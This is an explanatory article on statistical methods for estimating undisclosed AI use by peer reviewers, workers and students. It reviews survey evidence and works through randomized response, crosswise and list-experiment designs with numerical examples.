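# Measuring Undisclosed AI Use in Safety-Critical Professional Work and AI Research

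## Hidden AI use and why direct questions misstate it

Undisclosed AI use means using an AI system for a piece of work without telling the people who rely on that work. One example is a scientist who has a chatbot write her review of a paper and sends it to the journal as her own. Another is a doctor who lets a language model draft a discharge letter that the next doctor reads as a colleague's own account. People who hide their AI use from an editor or an employer often have reasons to hide it from a survey too, so researchers have borrowed indirect methods from the study of drug use and other behavior that people prefer not to admit. Some of these methods are survey designs that hide each person's answer but still let researchers estimate the group's total. Others analyze the text that people produce. All of them estimate prevalence, the share of a defined group (of people, documents or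 sentences) in which AI played a part.

### Undisclosed, forbidden and unchecked use

Much undisclosed AI use is not banned. *Secret Use of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the Association for Computing Machinery and Elsevier, two large academic publishers, allow authors to use generative AI but require them to say how they used it. An author who polishes a paper with ChatGPT and doesn't say so has used a permitted tool but broken the disclosure rule. Many workplaces have no such rule, so silence there may mean very little. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes a survey by the software company Slingshot in which 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet. The youngest mostly feared judgment. Among those aged 45 to 60, the most common reason (57%) was that they saw no need to mention it. Both groups count as undisclosed users here, although only the youngest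 employees are hiding their use.

Forbidden use differs from hidden use, since a person can use a banned tool openly. People also have trouble reporting forbidden use, because many do not know the rules. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 56% of employees said they had used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. Researchers have to word survey questions with this in mind. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who take part in paid online studies, and their sensitive item was whether the person had ever used an AI tool to help complete one. They note that a yes covers any such help over a lifetime, including help that the study's instructions allowed.

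Reliance means accepting AI output without checking it. A reviewer may verify every line a model wrote or read none of it, whether or not she declares her AI use. Two thirds of the employees in the Melbourne and KPMG survey said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 42% said they did so at least sometimes. An estimate of hidden use does not measure reliance, although the two are connected because a reader who does not know that a model wrote something has less reason to check it.

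That connection is why hidden AI use deserves separate attention in work where errors can injure people. Among the same employees, 56% reported making mistakes in their work because of AI. A nurse or structural engineer who doesn't know that a model produced a dose table or load calculation will trust it as they would a colleague's work, and won't know to look for the kinds of error that models make.

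The case is even stronger when the work is a check on other work, such as peer review, code review or a second reading of a scan. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious flaw in ten. If they err independently, one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If both adopt the verdict of the same model, and the model also misses one flaw in ten, then one in ten gets through. The editor, who sees two signed reviews, still believes the figure is one in a hundred. Real cases will fall between these two figures, but the editor cannot tell where without knowing how many reviewers use AI.

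### People, documents and sentences

To estimate prevalence, researchers must first define what they are counting and over what period. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of journals has 1,000 reviewers, and 300 of them used AI on their reviews last month. When asked directly in a survey, 100 of those 300 deny it. This example will be the test case for every method that follows.

The prevalence among reviewers is 30%. Suppose each of the 1,000 reviewers wrote four reviews of equal length, and the 300 who used AI did so for two of theirs. Then AI was used in 600 of 4,000 reviews, or 15%. If AI wrote a third of the text in those 600, it wrote the equivalent of 200 reviews, or 5% of all the text. All three percentages are correct for the same month at the same journals. They differ because they measure shares of reviewers, reviews and text, so a newspaper would be wrong to treat the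 sixfold gap between 30% and 5% as a disagreement.

Which measure to use depends on the purpose. A journal that wants to know how many people to train needs the share of reviewers who use AI. An author who wants to know the chance of receiving an AI-assisted review needs the share of reviews, and a researcher studying changes in scientific prose needs the share of text. None of these shares measures AI's influence on the decision, which is often what people care about most. A reviewer may ask a model whether to reject the paper and then argue for its answer in her own words, in which case the model may have determined the outcome without writing any of the review.

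The period a question covers can change the figure just as much. If the same 300 of 1,000 people use AI every month, prevalence is 30% over a month or a year. If each month's 300 users come first from those who haven't yet used it, all 1,000 will have used it by the end of the fourth month. The share of people who have "ever" used AI can therefore rise over time even when monthly use stays constant.

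Misreporting AI use in the survey is different from failing to disclose it to the editor. The 100 who deny their use in the survey are misreporting, because their answers are false. But a reviewer may answer an anonymous questionnaire truthfully after telling the journal nothing. If those who deny their use in the survey also kept it from the editor, there are at least 100 undisclosed users, and there could be as many as 300.

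### Why a larger sample does not help

When a survey asks the 1,000 reviewers directly, 200 say yes, so it gives an estimate of 20% when the true figure is 30%. This shortfall of 10 percentage points is bias, the amount by which a method misses the truth on average, no matter how many times it is repeated. Bias differs from standard error, which is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between an estimate and its long-run average.

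The general relation is simple. Let p be the true prevalence, d the share of users who deny it, and f the share of non-users who falsely claim use. The expected share of yes answers is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f.

With p = 0.3, d = 1/3 and f = 0, this comes to 0.2. Sample size does not affect this value. It affects only the standard error, which for a simple random sample of n people and a yes share of q is the square root of q(1 − q)/n. Researchers who draw samples of different sizes from a very large pool of reviewers who behave like those in the example can expect the following.

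| Reviewers asked | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Overall error (bias and chance combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4.0 points | 12% to 28% | 10.8 points |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1.3 points | 17.5% to 22.5% | 10.1 points |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.4 points | 19.2% to 20.8% | 10.0 points |

The last column is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. Increasing the sample a hundredfold lowers it by less than one point. A larger sample also makes researchers more confident of a wrong number. The interval will include the true 30% in roughly one in three samples of 100 respondents, but in almost no samples of 1,000.

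A survey can match the true rate of AI use even when people answer dishonestly, because false denials and false claims cancel out in the formula. If 100 of the 700 non-users falsely claimed to use AI, perhaps because their employer expected it of them, they would offset the 100 users who denied it. The survey would return exactly 30%, even though one answer in five was false.

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give survey answers that make one look good. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) review studies that could compare people's answers with individual benchmarks, and judge this bias a pervasive threat to survey data. They also warn that the standard remedies can backfire by confusing respondents or making a question seem more delicate. People can misreport AI use even when they aren't ashamed of it. They forget, and a reviewer who used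 a grammar tool that contains a language model may not think of that as AI.

### What students say about themselves and about others

*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026) is the best-known attempt to measure the bias for AI. Surveys had produced estimates of AI use up to 40 percentage points apart for the same kind of setting, and Ling, Kale and Imas examined whether social desirability could explain the gap. They surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago using indirect questioning, a technique from psychology in which people answer a question about themselves and then the same question about their peers. About 60% said they used AI, and about 90% said the average student did.

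Chance cannot explain the 30-point gap, because with 338 respondents the standard error on the 60% is under 3 points. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, the two questions should estimate the same quantity, since every respondent also belongs to the population of peers. If the estimates differ by 30 points, at least one of them must be wrong.

The 60% figure may be correct. Let T be the true prevalence, somewhere between 60% and 90%. The gap is then the sum of T − 60 points of denial and 90 − T points of overestimation of peers' use. If T is 90%, students estimate their peers' use correctly and a third of all users deny their own, the same fraction as among the invented reviewers. If T is 75%, denial and overestimation contribute equally to the gap, and one user in five denies use. If T is 60%, students report their own use truthfully but overestimate their peers'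 use. The survey results are consistent with all three cases.

People may well overestimate how much their peers use AI. The Hechinger Report's article on the study points out that research on drinking, drug use and casual sex often finds that students overestimate how much their peers do these things. AI use is also easy to see on laptop screens and comes up in conversation, while nothing similar draws attention to work done without it.

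Another difficulty is the wording. If students gave a yes-or-no answer about "the average student," as The Hechinger Report describes, the 90% may not estimate prevalence even if everyone is well informed. Imagine a campus where 60% of students use AI and everyone knows it. All of them could correctly say that the typical student uses AI, so the survey would show 60% against 100% even though nobody lied or made a mistake. The gap in reported frequency is harder to explain by wording. Imas told Chicago Booth Review, in *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), that the median answer for other students was four to five days a week, while the largest group put their own use at zero to one. That gap could still reflect any mixture of students denying their own use and overestimating that of others.

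Ling, Kale and Imas do offer evidence that students deny their own AI use. They showed the result to a separate sample of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most of the explanations involved shame, because admitting AI use meant admitting to laziness or to being unable to do the coursework alone. One respondent mentioned fear of expulsion. Another thought instead that a few heavy users had led everyone else to assume that most students used AI. The researchers conclude that social desirability is a key driver of the gap. Imas puts the true figure close to 90%, partly after seeing ChatGPT open on laptops from the back of a lecture room, but concedes that nobody can be sure without records of what students did on their computers.

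The second survey makes denial plausible, and denial probably played some part. But the survey collected students' theories about other students, which are open to the same errors as answers to the peer question. Observations from the back of the lecture room have a similar weakness, since visible use may be what leads people to overestimate how common it is. The true prevalence at Chicago was probably above 60%, but this design cannot determine by how much.

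The level is also out of date, because the researchers ran the survey in the winter of 2024–25. In spring 2026, Henricksen and Gallagher (2026), in *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally*, asked students at another university directly about their use, and 84% reported using generative AI at least once a week. Use may have grown, or students may have become less embarrassed about it. We can't distinguish these explanations by comparing answers to direct questions asked at different places and dates.

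Some survey designs use chance to keep the researcher from learning what any one person's answer meant. Imas points out that this helps people who fear a sanction, but does less for people who do not want to admit their AI use to themselves.

### Employees who say they hide it

Many surveys cover hidden AI use at work, and a good number of them put it at about a third. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 British workers for a report published in September 2026, and 31% said they used generative AI without their employer's knowledge, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*. A 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti across six rich countries found 32% keeping their use secret, according to EMARKETER's *AI at work*. In a poll of more than 1,500 people in Britain, one third said they did not tell bosses or senior colleagues about their AI use, as reported in HRreview's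 *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'*.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because other wordings give very different results. The Melbourne and KPMG survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, and 57% admitted to non-transparent use. This meant avoiding any mention of AI or presenting its output as their own, even if only rarely. Answers about openness vary even more. In the British poll, just 13% said they discussed their AI use openly with senior staff, whereas roughly three in four American knowledge workers told Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, that they were vocal about it with managers and peers. Some of this gap must reflect a real difference between the two groups of workers, but it is hard to believe that all of it does.

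Estimates of forbidden use vary just as widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of Deloitte's respondents had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66% of the office professionals surveyed by the software company PagerDuty had used AI tools for work while thinking that those tools were not permitted. Deloitte had 25,000 respondents, so the standard error on its figures is a fraction of a percentage point and chance explains almost none of the difference. Nearly all of it comes from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. Within Deloitte's survey, about three times as many people used AI without their employer's knowledge as used a tool the employer would object to, which suggests that much hidden use is not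 forbidden.

Workers have some reason to hide their AI use. In an Atlassian experiment, nearly 1,000 American knowledge workers rated a hypothetical colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Among Ivanti's respondents who kept their use secret, 36% liked having an advantage that others did not know about, and 27% cited imposter syndrome and not wanting people to question their abilities.

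All these surveys ask people directly whether they hide their AI use, a limitation that the surveys' headlines tend to leave out. People who admit it are hiding their use from a manager but not from the pollster, and those who hide it from both will say no. The University of Melbourne and KPMG acknowledge that their anonymous survey may still underreport the behavior. Such figures can reasonably be treated as minimums when the question is precise and people have no motive to exaggerate. When the question is as broad as whether someone has ever avoided mentioning AI, the figure is still a minimum, but the behavior it measures is too vaguely defined for it to be of much use.

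Trends in self-reported AI use can also mislead. Fortune (2025) reported that 48.8% of American workers surveyed by WalkMe, a software company, admitted hiding their AI use to avoid judgment, as did 53.4% of top executives. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in WalkMe's 2026 survey of 2,037 workers, 32.5% admitted passing off AI work as their own, down from 48.7% a year before. WalkMe attributes the drop to workers growing more comfortable with AI. That may be right, but the share would also fall if workers had stopped thinking of what they do as passing off AI work, or had become warier of admitting it.

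Records of what people do on their computers don't depend on people being candid. Claims Journal reports that Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks how data moves in hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees accessed AI through personal accounts. But such records are still incomplete. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in the same article, says employers often have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones.

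### Understated use and overstated benefit

The evidence so far concerns people who use AI and play it down. Scientists also declare AI use in their papers far less often than the text suggests. Where employers push AI, workers can feel pressure to overstate their use instead, as Imas predicted. Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* reports a survey of 1,047 professionals by the hiring platform Howdy, in which three quarters said they were expected to use AI at work and one in six said they pretended to. Whether people understate or overstate their use thus depends on who is asking and what they think that person wants. A peer reviewer at a journal that bans AI is more likely to deny using it than to exaggerate, while an engineer whose manager counts AI use in performance reviews may well exaggerate.

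People seem mainly to overstate the benefit of AI. Hale (2026) reports in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, and that some do so even when it slows them down. Platformer cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers in which 92% of daily AI users called themselves more productive than their peers, and suggests that part of the gain may be an illusion. People can also overstate the benefit sincerely, as software developers have done when estimating how much AI speeds them up. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 90% of workers felt confident using AI, while half said they had at some point spent longer getting it to do a task than the task would have taken by hand.

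The two errors could offset each other in some totals, but not reliably. If AI saved each of the 300 reviewers one hour last month, the true total is 300 hours. A survey finds only 200 users. If each of them claims an hour and a half, the estimated total is also 300 hours. If each claims two hours, the estimate is 400, a third too high, even though the survey missed a third of the users. Understanding AI's effect on a profession therefore requires measuring use and benefit separately and knowing the direction of the error in each.

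## Randomized response surveys

If a survey directly asks a reviewer about AI use she hasn't disclosed, she can admit it or lie. Randomized response lets her answer truthfully without admitting it. She privately rolls a die or uses another chance device, and the result partly determines her answer. The researcher can't tell from her answer whether she used AI, but can estimate how common AI use is in the whole group from everyone's answers and the known odds of the device.

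### Warner's spinner

The method goes back to Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), who used a spinner marked A and B. Each respondent spun it out of the interviewer's sight and said only whether it pointed to the letter of the group she belonged to. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* describes the same idea with two statements, one of which chance selects. The 1,000 invented reviewers, 300 of whom used AI last month, might read this:

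> Spin the spinner where nobody can see it. If it stops on A, consider the statement "I used an AI system on at least one review last month." If it stops on B, consider the statement "I did not use an AI system on any review last month." Tell us only whether your statement is true or false.

If the spinner stops on A three times in four, a reviewer who used AI has a 3/4 chance of saying "true", and one who didn't has a 1/4 chance. If 300 of 1,000 reviewers used AI, the researcher hears "true" on average from 225 of them and from 175 of the other 700, or 40% of all reviewers.

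To get from 40% back to 30%, let a be the probability that a user gives the telling answer (here "true"), b the probability that a non-user gives it, and p the prevalence. The expected share of telling answers is

q = b + (a − b)p,

and solving for p gives the estimate (q − b)/(a − b). With a = 3/4 and b = 1/4, that is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.30. The standard error is the square root of q(1 − q)/n, divided by (a − b).

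The formula for a direct question, p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f, has the same form, with 1 − d in place of a and f in place of b. In a direct survey, nobody knows how many users deny their use or how many non-users claim it. A randomized survey deliberately adds false signals, but the researcher sets their rate and can subtract them. Warner points out that a spinner that always stops on A turns the procedure into a direct question, and one that stops on A half the time yields no information.

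### Forced response and unrelated questions

Many people find it odd to judge a statement about what they did not do. The forced-response design drops the second statement:

> Roll a die and keep the result to yourself. If you rolled a 1, answer "yes." If you rolled a 6, answer "no." If you rolled any other number, answer this question truthfully: Did you use an AI system on any review last month?

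One respondent in six says yes because of the die. Four in six answer the question, and a share p of them say yes. Those who rolled a 6 add nothing. The expected yes rate is therefore

q = 1/6 + (2/3)p,

which for p = 0.3 comes to 36.7%. Rearranged, the estimate of p is 1.5q − 0.25. Of the 367 reviewers who say yes, about 167 rolled a 1. The other 200 come from the 667 who answered the question, and 200 out of 667 is 30%. Chance alone gives the yes rate a standard error of 1.5 points, and because the estimator multiplies the yes rate by 1.5, the standard error of the prevalence is 2.3 points.

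Researchers can use other chance devices. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German reference centre for ethics in the life sciences, describes a question on doping in which anyone whose mother was born between January and April answers yes regardless. No one is told to answer no regardless, so an athlete who follows the instructions and says no has not doped. Bogomolny's *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* uses two coins. The first determines whether the person answers truthfully or reports the result of the second. This gives the same odds of each answer as a spinner that stops on A three times in four.

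A forced yes can be unpleasant for someone with nothing to hide. Walt Simmons suggested giving such people a harmless question to answer instead, and *Unrelated question randomized response model* works out the theory. A reviewer might see:

> Roll a die and keep the result to yourself. If you rolled 1, 2, 3 or 4, answer question A. If you rolled 5 or 6, answer question B. A: Did you use an AI system on any review last month? B: Was your mother born between January and June?

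About half of all people would say yes to question B, so the expected yes rate is (2/3)p + (1/3)(1/2). This is the same as the forced-response formula, so it gives the same 36.7% and 2.3 points.

If the researcher doesn't know how many people would say yes to the harmless question, he needs two random subsamples with different odds of getting the AI question. Suppose question B asks about owning a bicycle, and 40% of reviewers own one. In the half-sample that gets the AI question on four faces of the die, 33.3% say yes. In the other half, which gets it on two faces, 36.7% do. Twice the first rate minus the second gives the share who would say yes to the AI question, here 30%, whatever the share of bicycle owners. But the standard error roughly doubles, to 4.7 points, so a harmless question with a known answer rate is well worth finding.

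### The crosswise design

The crosswise design, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, needs no die:

> Here are two questions. Please do not tell us your answer to either. A: Was your mother born in January, February or March? B: Did you use an AI system on any review last month? Tell us only whether your two answers are the same (both yes or both no) or different (one yes and one no).

About 25% of people have a mother born in those months. Among the 1,000 reviewers, 75 users answer yes to both questions and 525 non-users answer no to both, so 600 people, or 60%, choose "same." In general, the share of "same" answers is p/4 + (3/4)(1 − p), or 3/4 − p/2, so the estimate of p is 1.5 minus twice that share. The 60% has a standard error of 1.55 points, and because the formula doubles the share, the estimate of p has a standard error of 3.1 points.

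The crosswise design is mathematically equivalent to Warner's spinner, with the mother's birthday determining whether an AI user answers "same" or "different". *Pouring water into wine* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2019) explains that, unlike earlier designs, it doesn't let respondents protect themselves by choosing a particular answer. A worried reviewer can always say no after rolling a die, but neither "same" nor "different" sounds like a denial. *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) adds that the design is relatively easy to explain and suits online and paper questionnaires, where nobody is present to hand out a spinner.

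### What the privacy costs

The table compares the designs for the 1,000 reviewers, assuming that everyone follows the instructions. The telling answer is "true" in the spinner design, "different" in the crosswise design and "yes" in the other designs.

| Design | Users who give the telling answer | Non-users who give it | All reviewers who give it | Standard error | Chance that a person who gives it used AI |
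|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no denials | 100% | 0% | 30% | 1.4 points | 100% |
| Spinner, A three times in four | 75% | 25% | 40% | 3.1 points | 56% |
| Forced response | 83% | 17% | 36.7% | 2.3 points | 68% |
| Unrelated question, known rate of 50% | 83% | 17% | 36.7% | 2.3 points | 68% |
| Crosswise, harmless question true of 25% | 75% | 25% | 40% | 3.1 points | 56% |

More privacy means a larger standard error. To match the precision of 1,000 honest answers to a direct question, a forced-response survey needs about 2,500 respondents and a crosswise survey about 4,600. Better randomizing devices can't remove this tradeoff. Computer scientists measure this protection by how much more likely one person is than another to give a particular answer, a standard called local differential privacy. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) cites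 a proof that, for yes-or-no attributes, randomized response with suitable odds extracts the most information possible at a given level of protection.

The loss of precision is usually worth accepting if the method makes people answer honestly. If 100 of the 300 users deny their use, the direct question has an overall error of 10.1 points, compared with 2.3 for forced response and 3.1 for the crosswise design. Forced response becomes more accurate than the direct question once about 18 of the 300 users would lie when asked directly, and the crosswise design does once about 28 would. Warner made similar comparisons for samples of 1,000 and found large potential gains wherever direct answers were appreciably biased. He called the gains potential because his tables assume that respondents cooperate fully with the spinner.

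### When people refuse to say yes

The forced-response design is vulnerable to people who say no whatever the die shows. If 10% of all reviewers do so, the yes rate falls from 36.7% to 33%, and the estimate falls from 30% to 24.5%.

The estimate depends on who these people are. Suppose the 100 users who would deny their use if asked directly also say no here, whatever the die shows. They withhold forced yes answers as well as truthful ones, but the researcher still subtracts the forced yes answers they were expected to give. The estimate is then 17.5%, which is worse than the 20% from asking directly. To beat the direct question, the randomized design has to get more than 20 of those 100 people to follow the instructions without losing anyone else's cooperation.

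Non-users can distort the estimate just as much by not following the instructions. About 117 of the 700 non-users will roll a 1, which requires them to say yes to something they didn't do. If all of them say no instead, the estimate drops to 12.5%, even though every user has answered honestly. They have some reason to be reluctant. In the example, a reviewer who says yes has a 68% chance of being a user, so a non-user who follows the instructions appears more than twice as likely to be a user as she did before.

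John, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this explanation in nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018). In most of them, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and in several it was less accurate. Some estimates were negative. The forced-response formula can give a negative estimate when some people always say no. If nobody has used AI and 10% of people always say no, the yes rate is 15% instead of 16.7%, and the estimate is minus 2.5%.

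The experiments traced the problem to respondents' worry that others would misread an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely described it as desirable. A small change to the procedure, meant to ease the worry, also reduced the problem, especially when respondents had more reason to worry. A reviewer whose journal bans AI therefore has more reason to refuse a forced yes than one whose journal allows it, so the method may work worst where direct questions are least reliable.

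### Random answers and false positives

In the crosswise design people have no safe answer to retreat to, but they can still answer carelessly. Someone who doesn't read the instructions and clicks at random will choose "same" half the time. So would a group in which exactly half the members had used AI. The formula can't distinguish the two, so it counts people who answer at random as a group with 50% prevalence. If a share r of respondents answer this way, the expected estimate is

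(1 − r)p + r/2.

If 10% of answers are random, a true prevalence of 2% becomes 1.8% + 5% = 6.8%. The reviewers' 30% becomes 32%, and a true 90% would fall to 86%. Random answers always move the estimate towards 50%, and the relative error is largest when the behavior is rare.

Random answering undermines the usual way of testing these methods. Researchers have typically asked some respondents directly and others with a randomized question, then treated the higher estimate as more accurate. That reasoning holds if people sometimes falsely deny bad behavior but never falsely admit to it. But random answers can raise an estimate that would otherwise be below 50%, even if no more people tell the truth.

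Höglinger and Diekmann tested whether crosswise questions produce false positives by asking about two things that almost no respondent could have experienced: receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a tropical infection. They surveyed 1,685 members of a German online panel about organ donation and health, putting direct questions to a third of them and crosswise questions to the rest. The direct estimates were essentially zero, since none of 548 respondents reported receiving an organ and two of 547 reported having the disease, while the crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%.

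In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of excessive drinking was 12 points higher than the direct one. Earlier researchers would have taken that as a success. If random answers alone explained the false positives on the organ question, about 16% of people answered it at random, and the same rate could raise the drinking estimate by at most 8 points. The rest of the increase could reflect more honest answers, but it is small enough that much of it may be due to chance, and people may answer some questions more carelessly than others. Höglinger and Diekmann warn against interpreting any of the increase as greater honesty.

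They could also check individual answers, because they knew from earlier responses who held the Abitur, the German school-leaving certificate that gives access to university. On this question, the crosswise design had a false-positive rate of 7%, but the overall estimate was close to correct because false negatives almost cancelled the false positives. No single cause accounted for the errors. People who rushed through the instructions contributed, and the lack of a "don't know" option and harmless questions whose true yes rate differed from the assumed one probably did too.

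Their result casts doubt on much of the evidence for the method. Schnell and Thomas's *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* combined 141 items from 33 publications and found that crosswise estimates exceeded direct ones by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Random answers from 10% of respondents would produce almost exactly that gap if the true prevalence were 2%. Some of the 141 items were surely more common than that, and random answering would explain less of the gap for them, but the average alone doesn't show how much the design increases honest answering. Wolter and Diekmann's *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* later examined the same problem in both the crosswise design and the list experiment.

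### Corrections to the crosswise design

One modification splits the sample in two. Half the reviewers see a harmless question to which 25% of people would answer yes (whether their mother was born from January to March), and half see one to which 75% would (whether she was born from April to December). Both halves should give the same prevalence estimate. If 10% of people always choose "same," perhaps because it sounds more innocent, the estimates are 22% for the first half and 42% for the second, and the researcher can tell from the difference that something is wrong.

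This test does not detect random answers, which raise both estimates to 32% and leave the halves in perfect agreement. *Controlling social desirability bias* had this problem when it used the two-group version to measure Islamophobia on a university campus. The halves agreed and the estimate was significantly higher than the one from a direct question, but the data could not show whether respondents had been more honest or more careless. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) addresses this problem in the two-group version.

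A more direct solution comes from Atsusaka and Stevenson (2023), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*. They turn Höglinger and Diekmann's check into a correction by adding an anchor question, a second crosswise item on a sensitive matter whose true prevalence the researcher already knows. If that prevalence is zero, every positive estimate comes from random answers, and the share of people answering at random is twice the estimate. For the AI question, the corrected prevalence is then

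(crosswise estimate − r/2)/(1 − r).

Suppose the reviewers' survey gives 32% for AI use and 5% for the anchor. The share of random answers is then 10%, and the corrected estimate is (0.32 − 0.05)/0.9, or 30%. The same calculation brings 6.8% back to 2%. With 1,000 reviewers answering both questions, the correction raises the standard error from 3.1 to about 3.7 percentage points.

Atsusaka and Stevenson show in simulations that their estimator recovers the true prevalence when its assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that people answer the anchor question as carelessly as the question of interest. Höglinger and Diekmann's two impossible conditions imply random-answer rates of 16% and 10%, a difference that chance could produce in a sample of that size. The correction works well for common behavior but is easily thrown off by an error in this rate when the behavior is rare. Mistaking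 10% for 16% would change the reviewers' corrected estimate only from 30% to 28.6%, but if the true prevalence were 2%, the same mistake would give an estimate of −1.4%.

Researchers also need a suitable anchor. For reviewers, it could be whether they have used a named AI tool that does not exist, provided that few people mistakenly think they have. Asking a separate group the same question directly would test this, as it did for the question about donated organs.

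### The Dutch survey of research misconduct

*Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method about 50 years after Warner's paper, despite many advances in its theory. Crosswise surveys have since measured corruption and involvement in the drug trade. Surveys of scientists are the most instructive for measuring hidden AI use, because scientists have careers to lose and usually understand how a die roll masks an individual's answer.

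*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports an online survey of academic researchers at 22 Dutch universities and university medical centers. The team sent 63,778 emails, and 6,813 people completed the questionnaire. Respondents answered direct questions about 11 questionable practices, such as leaving valid negative results unpublished. Because randomized response takes longer, the team used it only for the two most serious acts, fabricating and falsifying data. An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years (95% interval 2.9% to 5.7%), and an estimated 4.2% had falsified data (2.8% to 5.6%).

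The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which matches what we would expect from a die-based forced-response design with 6,813 people. Asking the same people directly would have given a standard error of 0.25 points. When the behavior is rare, even a survey this large provides little information about differences between small groups of researchers.

Non-compliance is a bigger worry than chance. Given the odds of the die, a measured 4.3% would correspond to a true rate of 5.8% if 5% of the Dutch respondents always said no, or 1.9% if 5% answered at random. Gopalakrishna and colleagues describe randomized response as well validated and report more misconduct than earlier surveys had found. John and colleagues' experiments give reason to suspect an underestimate, but Höglinger and Diekmann's false positives are a reason not to assume that a higher figure is more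 accurate, although they come from the crosswise design. Rates of around 4% are plausible, but if a small number of respondents didn't follow the instructions, the true rates could be about half as high or a third higher.

The response rate also limits the survey. Gopalakrishna and colleagues could reliably calculate it only for the eight of 22 institutions that supported the survey, where it was 21.2%. Randomized response protects people who take part but has no effect on those who delete the invitation. Suppose all 700 non-users among the 1,000 reviewers answer a crosswise survey, but only 150 of the 300 users do. Even if everyone who responded answered honestly, the survey would find a prevalence of 17.6% instead of 30%.

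The Dutch survey took other precautions that a survey of AI use could copy. An outside company sent the invitations, stored no IP addresses, and handed over anonymized answers only after the researchers had registered their analysis plan. The researchers could still study which kinds of scientists admitted misconduct, because statistical models can account for the noise from the chance device. Scientists who thought reviewers were likely to detect bad practice reported less misconduct. Fear of detection may have deterred misconduct or made them less willing to admit it in the survey.

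### Applications to AI use

Very few researchers have used randomized response to measure AI use. The one clear case is *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Joerling and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 498 students from three faculties of a large European university. It used the technique to estimate how many had cheated in examinations with unauthorized AI tools. Given the sample size and the odds of the die used to randomize answers, an estimate of a true 10% rate would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Such a survey could distinguish rare from common cheating but could not track a modest change from one year to the next. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) also surveyed students, in this case in Vietnam, but used a list experiment.

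There appears to be no published randomized response survey of AI use by peer reviewers, engineers, clinicians or AI company staff. Students are a poor substitute because cheating on an exam breaks a clear rule, whereas a reviewer or doctor may not know whether a rule exists. Professionals also have more to lose from an answer that looks like an admission, which would make the problem John and colleagues found more serious.

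*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* applies randomized response to text instead of people, to estimate the total amount of watermarked text without exposing individual users. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider can plant in a model's output so that others can recognize the text later. If software does the randomizing, nobody can refuse to give a forced yes or click at random. The estimate would still leave out text from models without a watermark and AI help that left no text.

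## List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents read a few statements and report only how many are true of them. A random half of the sample sees an extra statement about the sensitive behavior, and the difference between the two halves' average counts estimates how common that behavior is. Randomized response requires some people who haven't engaged in the behavior to give an answer that looks like an admission, and many of them refuse. List experiments avoid this problem because nobody answers yes or no. According to Blair and Imai's *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* (2012), most people can see why reporting only a count protects them, but many find it hard to see why the chance device in randomized response would.

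### Subtracting one average from another

A random half of the 1,000 invented reviewers might see this:

> How many of these statements are true of you? Please give only the number and do not say which ones.
>
> 1. I wrote part of a review in the evening last month.
> 2. I reviewed for two or more journals last month.
> 3. I turned down an invitation to review last month.
> 4. I have been the chief editor of a journal.

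The other half see the same four statements and a fifth: "I used AI to write part of a review last month." Suppose the fifth statement is true of all 300 users, with 150 in each half. The counts might then look like this.

| Number of true statements | Reviewers who see four statements | Reviewers who see five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 35 |
| 1 | 140 | 113 |
| 2 | 190 | 175 |
| 3 | 100 | 127 |
| 4 | 20 | 44 |
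| 5 | – | 6 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.10 |

Because people were randomly assigned a list, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages. The 0.30 difference between the averages therefore comes from the AI statement, so the estimated prevalence is 30%. Most individual counts reveal little about whether someone used AI. For example, of the 127 people who count three statements on the longer list, 57 used AI and 70 did not.

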